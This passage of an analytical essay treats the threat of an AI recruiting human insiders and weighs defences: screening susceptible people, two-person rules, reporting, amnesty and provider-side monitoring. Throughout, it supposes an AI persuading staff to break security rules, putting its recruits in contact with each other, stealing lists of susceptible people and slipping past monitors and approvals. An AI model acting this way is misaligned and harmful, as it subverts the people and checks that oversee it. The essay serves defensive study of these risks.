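
Under what Rose called the high-risk strategy, doctors screen people for a risk factor such as high blood pressure and treat those who have it. Under the population strategy, a country tries to lower everyone's blood pressure, for instance by changing what people normally eat.

Rose saw advantages in treating people at high risk. The advice suits them, they have a reason to follow it, and doctors spend their time where it does the most good. In one of his trials, researchers screened about 20,000 London civil servants, picked out some 1,500 smokers with other signs of high risk, and offered counseling to a random half of them. Rose thought the counseling worked very well because these men knew they had a special reason to quit.

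But he also showed that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In the figures he used, women aged 40 or over were by far the most likely to have a baby with Down's syndrome, but they had only 1 percent of all babies, so they accounted for 13 percent of cases. Women under 30 had about half of the babies with the syndrome, though their risk was less than 1 in 1,000.

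The same can happen with recruits. In a population of a million, suppose that 100 people have an even chance of agreeing to a request and everyone else has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The AI can expect 50 recruits from the susceptible group and about 100 from the rest. The susceptible group would supply most of the recruits only if its members were more than about 10,000 times as likely to agree as other people. A ratio that high is quite possible for a serious crime that ordinary people would almost never commit. For a small favor that 1 ordinary person in 100 would do, the ratio can't exceed 100, even if everyone in the susceptible group is certain to agree.

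Rose wanted to reduce the number of cases, so preventing a third of them would have been a success. But an AI that needs three recruits could get them from either group in this example, so protecting only one group would hardly reduce its chances.

Rose also pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, lung cancer would look like a genetic disease to researchers, because smoking could not explain why one person got it and another did not. Similarly, if everyone at a company worked with the same AI all day, investigators studying the people the AI recruited might find debts and grudges but overlook the exposure those people shared with their colleagues.

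*Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot's commentary on Rose's paper, describes a study of British civil servants. Age, smoking and job level explained only 7 percent of the individual variation in deaths from lung cancer, yet 95 percent of those deaths were among smokers. A factor can therefore cause nearly every case and still be a poor predictor of who will be next.

### Do the extremes follow the average?

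Lowering everyone's susceptibility would be more promising if the extremes reliably moved with the average. Rose and Day tested whether this happens with health measures in *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (1990). Across 52 populations in 32 countries, they compared the average of each measure with the share of people above a fixed limit. The correlation was 0.97 for alcohol consumption and heavy drinking, 0.94 for body mass index and obesity, 0.85 for blood pressure, and 0.78 for sodium intake, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They concluded that the distribution moves up and down as a whole.

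This resembles the earlier bell-curve example, in which a small shift in the average greatly reduced the tail. However, part of the correlation is automatic, because heavy drinkers themselves raise the average. Obesity and high blood pressure are also common conditions, and the pattern may not hold for a trait found in 1 person in 10,000.

The comparison was also between whole societies whose people had eaten and drunk differently all their lives, so it did not test whether a particular measure, such as a warning, changes the extremes as much as the average.

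Rose's explanation of why populations move together may be more useful here than the correlations. He argued that people find it hard to eat or drink differently from their friends, so changing what is normal affects even those who would ignore a doctor's advice. If everyone in an office routinely told a colleague about any odd request from an AI, a highly persuadable employee might do so out of habit, though no experiment has tested this.

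### When a few people account for most of the harm

Research on online misinformation provides a better case for concentrating defenses on a small group. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed this research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* and found that most people see little false or extreme content, while a small fringe with strong motives seeks it out. In one study they cite, less than 1 percent of Americans consumed 85 percent of the vaccine-skeptical content. In another, 6.3 percent of YouTube users accounted for 79.8 percent of exposure to extremist channels.

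Budak and colleagues want platforms to measure exposure among these heavy users as well as typical users. AI companies could similarly publish persuasion test results for the most affected participants alongside the average.

Sharing is even more concentrated. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) studied 664,391 registered US voters during the 2020 election. Of these, 2,107 people, or 0.3 percent, posted 80 percent of the links to fake news sites. About 5 percent of the voters followed at least one of these "supersharers". Few supersharers were bots, and most of their posts were retweets, apparently made by hand.

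The researchers suggest that a platform could greatly reduce exposure to fake news by targeting supersharers or by limiting retweets. A retweet limit applies to everyone but affects only people who retweet a lot, so nobody has to decide who is susceptible. A comparable rule for chatbots might pause any conversation in which the AI asked for a password, which would protect the most persuadable users without identifying them.

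Finding potential recruits would be much harder than finding supersharers, because a recruit might act only once and in private, while supersharers publicly posted an average of 2.8 links to fake news sites a day. Age, sex and party would not have been enough to identify the supersharers. They were 58 years old on average, 59 percent were women and 64 percent were Republicans, but a great many people who share no fake news also fit this description.

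Targeting a fringe group may also just move it elsewhere. Budak and colleagues report that when the far-right social network Parler went offline in 2021, people's overall consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall, because they turned to similar sites.

Misinformation can also do most of its harm through small effects on many people. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report about research on Facebook posts, compares two kinds of links about COVID vaccines. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were more persuasive to people who saw them, but few people did, so they lowered the intention to get vaccinated by only 0.05 percentage points per user. Vaccine-skeptical links without a flag lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. For a vaccination campaign, the unflagged links were the bigger problem, but a few people could have changed their minds completely without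 it showing in these averages.

### Finding one person in 10,000

A tail-targeted defense needs a way to identify highly susceptible people. If q is the share of people who are highly susceptible, s the share of them that a test catches, and f the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged person is highly susceptible is

s × q / (s × q + f × (1 − q))

If 1 person in 10,000 is highly susceptible, a population of a million includes 100 such people. A test that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else would flag 90 highly susceptible people and 49,995 others, so only about 1 in 560 flagged people would be highly susceptible. The test would also miss 10 of the 100, which could be enough for an AI that needed to recruit only three.

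Even this test is probably better than anything available. In a British project on heart disease, doctors combined the usual risk factors with early signs of illness to pick out the 2 percent of men in greatest danger. Over five years, 22 percent of these men had a heart attack, compared with 4 percent of all the men. But they accounted for only 12 percent of the heart attacks, according to Rose's figures.

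The table shows how the result changes with smaller groups, a second test or a different kind of evidence. The second test is given only to people the first one flagged. It is as accurate as the first, and its errors are independent. The different kind of evidence is a warning behavior, such as agreeing to break a security rule for an AI. Half of the highly susceptible people show it, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the others.

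| Group and method | Highly susceptible people flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are highly susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million people, one test | 90 of 100 | 49,995 | 1 in 560 |
| 1 million people, two tests | 81 of 100 | 2,500 | 1 in 32 |
| 2,000 insiders, one test | 0.18 of 0.2 | 100 | 1 in 560 |
| 2,000 insiders, two tests | 0.16 of 0.2 | 5 | 1 in 32 |
| 2,000 insiders, one test, with 1 in 1,000 highly susceptible | 1.8 of 2 | 100 | 1 in 57 |
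| 1 million people, warning behavior | 50 of 100 | 100 | 1 in 3 |

Screening only insiders makes the test's mistakes manageable, though the test is no more accurate, because an employer can talk to 100 people but not to 50,000. A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's, but someone who hides a debt from one interviewer will probably hide it from the next.

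Acting on people's behavior gives far fewer false alarms, but it misses those who have not yet shown warning signs. By the time others do, the AI may already have achieved some of its goals.

The US Defense Department's personnel security research center, which also studied American spies, considered whether all applicants should take psychological tests. In *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) concluded that they should not. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed nine experts, all of whom favored testing more applicants but not everyone. The report recommends starting with people in senior or sensitive jobs and using the results to choose a smaller number for a fuller evaluation.

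One reason to single out the most persuadable people is to save clinicians' time. The only assessment designed specifically for security takes a clinician three to three and a half hours per person. Assessing 2,000 insiders would take at least 6,000 hours, while assessing 100 flagged by a quicker test would take about 300.

Accuracy is another problem. Baweja and colleagues found that traits such as narcissism and introversion are linked to insider attacks, but are so common that using them for prediction would produce many false alarms. Applicants also have good reason to lie. In research that Baweja and colleagues cite, between 24 and 50 percent of applicants deliberately distorted their answers to look better.

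They also recommend further assessment when coworkers or supervisors report a problem, because risk changes over time. Rose made a similar point about medicine, where screening can never stop because every generation includes new susceptible people.

This research is about people who deliberately harm their employer, so a test for narcissism or resentment might not identify someone whom an AI could use without their knowledge. In Anthropic's trial with 50 specialists, most people followed the agent's choices, so there may be no small group that is especially susceptible to that kind of influence.

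### People who work with nuclear weapons

The United States has run a targeted program for the people who handle its nuclear weapons since the early 1960s. The rules are in the Department of Defense's manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), amended in 2022. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025), everyone selected is subject to drug testing and needs a security clearance. Some people involved in nuclear command and control may also have to take random lie-detector tests.

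The program chooses people by their access and then watches their behavior, much as Baweja and colleagues recommend. It can cover only part of a base's staff. Abrams, a researcher at Stanford University, reported that 1,024 of the roughly 5,000 servicemen at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State were in the program. They were responsible for 1,700 nuclear weapons.

GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), an audit for the Secretary of Defense, gives the clearest figures. About 66,500 people were in the program in 1990. Over several years, it permanently removed fewer than 4 percent of its members each year, which at its 1990 size would be at most about 2,660 people. The reasons included drug or alcohol abuse, negligence, serious crimes and poor health.

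We can't tell from these removals how much harm the program prevented, because nobody knows what those people would have done had they stayed. If 1 in 10,000 of the staff were highly susceptible to recruitment, that would be about seven people. Even if all seven were among the 2,660 people removed in a single year, only about 1 removal in 380 would have stopped a potential recruit. Many of the other removals could still be justified, since a guard who drinks heavily is dangerous whether or not anyone could recruit him.

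Most of the known failures involve warning signs that never reached a supervisor. In one case that the Navy reported in 1991, a man who had talked about suicide and reincarnation killed himself on guard duty. His colleagues had not reported the talk because he was always joking. In another, colleagues knew that a man carried an unauthorized handgun, drank too much and said he would have no problem killing anyone. He killed three people and then himself. A Pentagon official told GAO that reports from colleagues rarely alerted supervisors to problems. A revised directive, then in draft, would require people to make such reports.

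The Los Angeles Times (2018) describes a more recent failure at a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, where airmen bought, used and distributed LSD for months before a careless social media post exposed them. The Air Force disciplined 14 of them. Not everyone on such a base is in the reliability program, so this case is weaker evidence about the program than the Navy case.

Careful selection can also make an organization complacent. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* contrasts diamond and gambling companies, which assume that some employees will steal, with organizations that see their staff as a carefully screened elite. Its first lesson is not to assume that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere. An AI company that trusted its staff because they had passed a test could make the same mistake.

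### Chatbot users in distress

AI companies already treat some users differently, though to protect their health, not to prevent recruitment. OpenAI's 2025 report on sensitive conversations describes how the company responds to users who show signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or unusual attachment to ChatGPT. With advice from more than 170 mental health experts, the company trained the model to recognize distress, calm the conversation and direct people toward professional help. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

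OpenAI estimated that these changes made ChatGPT's replies fall short of the company's standards 65 to 80 percent less often. Clinicians who compared replies in difficult conversations found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

These figures measure what the chatbot wrote, not what happened to its users. A reply can meet OpenAI's standards without making anyone less deluded or more likely to see a doctor. Current chatbots still reinforced delusions in the DelusionEval tests.

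The approach has a big advantage as a way of targeting help, though, because its mistakes do little harm. A healthy user who is wrongly flagged gets a more cautious reply or an unnecessary hotline number. That is acceptable even when most flags are wrong, whereas an employer who dismissed people on the same evidence would do a great deal of harm.

A chatbot that was trying to recruit people could not be trusted to flag its own conversations, so a separate system would have to flag them. Wachowiak and colleagues' trial of private alerts suggests this could work. But a system that looked for distress would miss many potential recruits. Most of the Israelis who spied for Iran did it for money, and someone calmly negotiating a price may show no distress.

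### The costs of being singled out

Screening can increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Baweja and colleagues warn that screening for mental health problems may increase stigma and lead people to avoid treatment. An employee who fears losing their job may hide depression that a doctor could have treated, and confide in a chatbot instead.

Asking narrower questions gives fewer people a reason to lie. In 2017 the US government limited the mental health questions on its security clearance form to matters that research had linked to how well people protect secrets, such as psychotic disorders and psychiatric hospitalization. But a diagnosis is still a weak guide to what any one person will do.

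Excluding people because of their traits would also be unfair to nearly all of them. If only 1 in 560 flagged people were highly susceptible, an employer would turn away more than 550 others for each one. Some of the traits that Lopez linked to promoting AI personas, such as mental illness, neurodivergence and brain injury, are disabilities or closely related to them, and Lopez's impressions are far too weak a basis for denying anyone a job. A fairer rule would apply only to a few dangerous systems, and would limit a person's access only because of something they had done.

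Privacy is harder to protect, because the best evidence of susceptibility is often in conversations about debt, grief or loneliness. People who take jobs working with nuclear weapons agree to close scrutiny in return for unusual responsibility, but ordinary chatbot users have not agreed to it. A company could reduce the intrusion by changing how the chatbot responds during the conversation, without keeping a record or telling anyone else.

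Keeping a record would create another danger, because a recruiter could use a list of highly susceptible people to decide who to approach. Suppose every highly susceptible person in the population of a million would agree to a request, nobody else would, and 1 in 100 of those who refuse would report it. An AI that approached people at random would have about a 1 percent chance of gaining a recruit before the first report. That chance would rise to 15 percent if the AI stole the list of people flagged by one test, and to 76 percent if it stole the list from two tests.

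Better screening therefore makes a stolen list more dangerous. Deleting flags quickly or storing them where no AI system could read them would help. A chatbot could still work out from its own conversations who was susceptible, but it couldn't use another AI's results.

Many of these problems are less serious when people who are flagged get support instead of being excluded. Support might mean a confidential adviser, help with debts, or a colleague who checks unusual requests from an AI. Suppose half of the employees in a crisis would come forward if they expected help, and the help would make half of those employees safe. Support would then protect a quarter of the people in crisis. Exclusion would do better only if the employer could find more than a quarter of them, even though they would all have a reason to hide.

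The nuclear program tries to combine the two. GAO reports that removal is not officially a punishment, and that the program encourages people to step aside temporarily when stress or illness might affect their judgment. They can return once an official and, if necessary, a doctor approve. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps*, people involved in some drug and alcohol incidents can also return to critical posts after rehabilitation. The chance to return gives people a reason to admit a problem early, although the Navy deaths show that colleagues may stay silent anyway.

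An employer could also offer support to everyone and let people decide whether they need it, which would avoid both the test and the list. But the people who need it most may not use it, just as most hospital employees who clicked on a fake phishing email never finished the lesson. Someone who has already decided to help an AI has no reason to ask for support. For such people, an employer would have to rely on withdrawing access when they break a rule or try to get around a safeguard.

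## Can institutions make a few recruits insufficient?

Withdrawing someone's access after they break a rule is too late if the AI needed only one broken rule. Institutions can also arrange work so that no one person can complete a dangerous act, and so that people who receive a suspicious request are likely to report it. These defenses work even if no one knows who is persuadable. They raise the number of recruits a plan needs, raise the report rate, or limit the harm one recruit can do, rather than lowering the conversion rate.

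### Requiring a second person

Under a two-person rule, nobody can perform a critical act alone. The best-known example is the launch of nuclear missiles. Each of the two officers in a Minuteman crew can open only one of the two locks on the safe that holds the codes for checking a launch order. To launch, they must turn two keys at the same moment, and the slots are too far apart for one person to reach both.

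A U.S. Air Force instruction (2020) applies the same idea to people who handle the weapons. Both members of a team must belong to the personnel reliability program, know the safety requirements of the task, and be able to spot a wrong action promptly. They must also stop and report any wrong action, and failing to do so is an offense under military law. A manager who approved software changes without understanding them would not meet this standard.

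Banks use a similar rule for payments, which one employee enters and another approves. Separation of duties extends the idea to a whole process by giving its steps to different people. For example, the employee who chooses a supplier cannot also approve the invoice or check the accounts. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which apply to US government agencies, include a section on separation of duties. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) recommends combining it with least privilege, which means giving people only the access their jobs require. Least privilege limits what even a recruit acting alone can do.

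If an AI has a 1 percent chance of recruiting each of two people, and the chances are independent, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of recruiting both. Requiring a second signature therefore cuts the risk a hundredfold without making either person less persuadable.

### When one recruit makes another more likely

Multiplying the two chances is valid only if they are independent. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how the same calculation has misled engineers. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean when volcanic ash clogged them. The aviation industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down because of a software error and passed control to an identical backup, which had the same error and shut down too.

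Recruits can also have a common cause. Suppose that once the AI has recruited the first person, it succeeds with the second 20 percent of the time. Its chance of recruiting both is then 1 in 500, twenty times as high as before. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) reports that Russia's nuclear weapons guards add a third person. Adding a third person might not help much, though. If the AI succeeds with the third person half the time once it has the first two, its chance of recruiting all three is 1 in 1,000, so the third person only halves the risk.

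The second person might be so much easier to recruit for several reasons. If one AI talks to both, an offer or argument that worked on the first may work on a colleague with the same job and worries. The AI could also give both the same false information, so that each seems to confirm what the other has heard. Or the first recruit could vouch for the request, so that it comes from a trusted colleague instead of a machine. Friends and relatives recruited about a third of the American spies who did not volunteer.

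The problem is worse when people help without knowing it. In Anthropic's trial with 50 specialists, participants chose the option their AI agent favored 86 percent of the time. If a decision needed two such specialists to agree, and both consulted the same agent, they would both choose its option about 74 percent of the time, even if they decided separately. If the second specialist worked without the agent and was equally likely to choose either option, the figure would fall to 43 percent. But serious flaws were much more common in analyses done without AI, so giving the second specialist an AI from a different developer might be a reasonable compromise.

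The table shows how much these details matter in an organization with 200 employees, if the AI has a 1 percent chance of recruiting each of them.

| Who can approve the act | Chance that the AI can get it approved |
|---|---|
| Any one employee | 87% |
| Any two employees together | 60% |
| Both members of any of 100 fixed pairs, recruited independently | 1% |
| Both members of any of 100 fixed pairs, with a 20% chance of recruiting the second once the AI has the first | 18% |

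A two-person rule loses most of its protection if any two employees can act together, because the AI can put its recruits in touch with each other. Choosing the second person at random for each request is much safer. If the AI had recruited two of the 200 employees and one of them submitted a request, there would be only a 1 in 199 chance that it went to the other recruit instead of an honest colleague.

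The Air Force instruction also bars two people with only interim certification from forming a team, and bars a guard who controls entry to a restricted zone from forming one with someone inside it.

Insiders do sometimes work together. GAO (1999) warned US agencies that collusion can defeat internal controls. In their American Academy of Arts and Sciences guide to insider threats, Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan cite a database in which about 10 percent of the crimes involved several insiders. This figure suggests that insiders influence one another, because two who turned to crime independently would very rarely do so in the same place at the same time. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

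The guide's clearest example is the robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland in 2004. Two managers had to work together to open the vault, but the robbers took both men's families hostage and stole £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, and a court acquitted him. The robbers used force, not persuasion, but the two-person rule failed because the same outsiders put pressure on both managers, and it might fail against an AI for the same reason.

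### Safeguards that existed only on paper

A second signature also adds little protection if the person signing doesn't check the request. Suppose either member of a pair can start an action, and the other signs without checking 90 percent of the time. One recruit is then usually enough, and the AI has two people to try, so its chance of success is about 1.8 percent, compared with 1 percent when one person can act alone. The pair is safer than one person only if its members check more than about half of the time.

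Sagan similarly argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites can make the sites less secure. A new guard might be working for the attackers, and guards may do less because they count on one another. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a growing security force in *How a System Backfires*, and the results supported both concerns. Bunn replied that there was no public data on how strong these effects are, and that a larger force can at least spare enough people for a two-person rule.

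The Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee shows how far practice can depart from the rules. Its guards earned "outstanding" scores in mock attacks until 2003, and their employer collected $2.2 million in bonuses. Investigators then found that managers had been telling the guards in advance which buildings the mock attackers would target. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences and reached a building that held enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. A new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras for checking alarms had been broken for months, and the guards had apparently grown tired of responding.

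Someone who approves hundreds of routine requests a day could easily fall into the same habit. An employer can check for this by occasionally sending reviewers a request they should refuse, as long as nobody warns them.

Trust in colleagues can weaken a safeguard too. In 1984, after Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer edge of her compound. She refused, saying she could not claim to be secular if she removed people from one community. Two of the guards, one of them a longtime favorite of hers, then killed her. Moving every Sikh guard would have been unfair to nearly all of them. Bunn and Sagan draw the lesson that people tend to assume someone they like is also trustworthy, which applies regardless of religion. A two-person rule might not have saved Gandhi, since the two guards were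 working together.

### What makes people report

Workers can ignore a duty to report, just as they can ignore two-person rules. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required them to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none did. Yemen arrested Mobley in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

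In one study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97 percent had worried a supervisor or coworker before the sabotage. The study did not count the employees who worried someone and never did any harm, so it does not show that reporting every worry would have been practical.

Bunn and Sagan also discuss Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. For years he had defended suicide bombers to colleagues and superiors. Removing an officer was long and laborious, some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim would look discriminatory, and Hasan was about to move to another base anyway. His colleagues would have had to spend time and effort to report him, and they lost nothing by staying silent.

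In *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), 14,773 employees of a large company received simulated phishing emails over 15 months and could easily report anything suspicious by pressing a button. They kept reporting at a steady rate, and those who learned that they had been right to report an email later reported more. The researchers estimate that if a real campaign targeted 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes.

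One report can protect everyone who receives the same approach. In the last five months of the study, employees sent in 918 reports of real phishing emails. The researchers searched for similar messages and linked these reports to 252 campaigns that had sent 28,830 emails. Acting on the reports would have protected even the most gullible of the other recipients, because they would not have had to recognize the emails themselves.

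These report rates are far higher than the 1 percent used in the earlier calculations. At a rate of 8 to 25 percent, the AI that preselected promising people would have a 17 to 40 percent chance, rather than 84 percent, of gaining a recruit before the first report. But a fake email is easier to recognize than a request from a chatbot that someone has trusted for months. Report rates also differed between groups. Employees who used computers mainly for one specialized program were the most likely to fall for the emails, and they reported only 7.6 percent of them, compared with 22 percent for frequent computer users. An AI that looked for susceptible people might therefore meet fewer who would report it.

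Reports also create work, but the amount can be small. Besides the simulated emails, employees reported 7,191 messages, most of them harmless or ordinary spam. An automatic filter handled nearly all of these, leaving people to decide about 1.5 cases a day. But the people who handle reports need supervision. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, could search the bureau's records to see whether anyone was investigating him.

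People who have already done what the persuader asked are much less likely to report it. Among employees who fell for a simulated phishing email and did not see a training page, only 6 percent reported it immediately, though nearly all of those who did also admitted their mistake. Lain and colleagues did not test whether an amnesty would have led more of them to report, and its effect on people recruited by an AI is unknown.

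An amnesty for recruits who confess could help a lot when a plan needs several people. If each of three recruits has a 10 percent chance of confessing, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one will. If an amnesty raised each recruit's chance to 40 percent, the chance of at least one confession would rise to 78 percent. Some people might take the AI's money and confess later, so an employer could limit the amnesty to those who come forward before any harm occurs.

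### What only the AI provider can see

A person who receives a request from a chatbot sees only one conversation, while the company that runs the chatbot could compare millions. A request for an introduction to a colleague may seem innocent by itself, but it would look suspicious if the AI had asked 300 employees of one firm for the same thing in a week.

The more people the AI approaches, the more likely the company is to notice. A monitor that catches only 1 percent of recruitment attempts has a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 100 attempts, and is almost certain to catch at least one of 1,000.

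A monitor that looks for recruitment attempts will also flag innocent conversations. Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are recruitment attempts. If the monitor catches a tenth of the attempts and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the other conversations, investigators will receive 100 real cases mixed with about 1,000 mistakes. The real cases may involve the same request or the same employer, which the mistakes mostly won't, so grouping similar cases could reveal a campaign that no single conversation would. This works best against an AI that searches a large population for recruits, because an AI that pursues only one particular insider leaves no group of cases to find.

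Companies can already search conversations for rare patterns on a large scale, as Anthropic did in its study of disempowerment. But that study did not cover recruitment, and it used Claude models to rate Claude's conversations. If a model were misaligned, a monitor built from the same model might share the fault, as Ariane 5's backup computer shared the fault of its main one.

Such a search seriously intrudes on privacy, because it covers the conversations of everyone who uses the chatbot. A company could reduce the intrusion by searching only for what the AI asks people to do, and by letting investigators read only conversations that belong to a suspicious group.

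A provider also sees only the conversations on its own service. If someone runs a model on their own computers, no company can compare its conversations. A provider can no longer see a conversation once it moves to a messaging app or phone call, though it could treat the AI's suggestion to move as a warning sign.

Other companies or the police may see the rest, but this helps only if they share what they know. Before the Fort Hood shooting, two offices of a counterterrorism task force knew that Hasan had been exchanging emails with an extremist preacher. Neither was monitoring the emails, and each thought the other was.

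### Delay, and roles that nobody listed

Checking takes time and staff. If engineers make 200 changes a day and a second person needs 15 minutes to check each one, that takes 50 hours, or about a day's work for six people. It also causes delays, because two people who are each available 90 percent of the time are both available only about 81 percent of it. A small team may not have a second qualified person at all. The U.S. Air Force allows exceptions when an emergency threatens people or the security of a weapon, but requires a report afterward.

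Rules that seem pointless also lead people to ignore the useful ones. Bunn and Sagan cite an estimate that at least 30 percent of the security rules in any large organization are useless or harmful, and recommend finding and removing such rules. This is a good reason to apply strict two-person rules to only a few acts.

But someone then has to decide which acts are dangerous, and an AI might find one that nobody listed. Human insiders in the study of computer sabotage often used routes into the system that their employers did not know existed. Bunn makes the same point about nuclear sites, where designers of a defense have to anticipate intelligent attackers who may think of something the designers missed.

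Least privilege helps because it limits everyone's access by default, so nobody has to predict which role an AI would find useful. Organizations can also pay people to search for weaknesses before an attacker does. Bunn and Sagan recommend choosing creative people for this and quote a security researcher's maxim that an assessment is worthless if it finds few or no weaknesses.

Both methods work only within an organization's own boundaries. For example, a company that used the open-source software that Mythos 5 tried to corrupt could have had excellent rules for its own staff without realizing that the project maintainer's approval also mattered. These rules also wouldn't stop people from doing lawful favors for an AI, because one person is allowed to do each favor alone.
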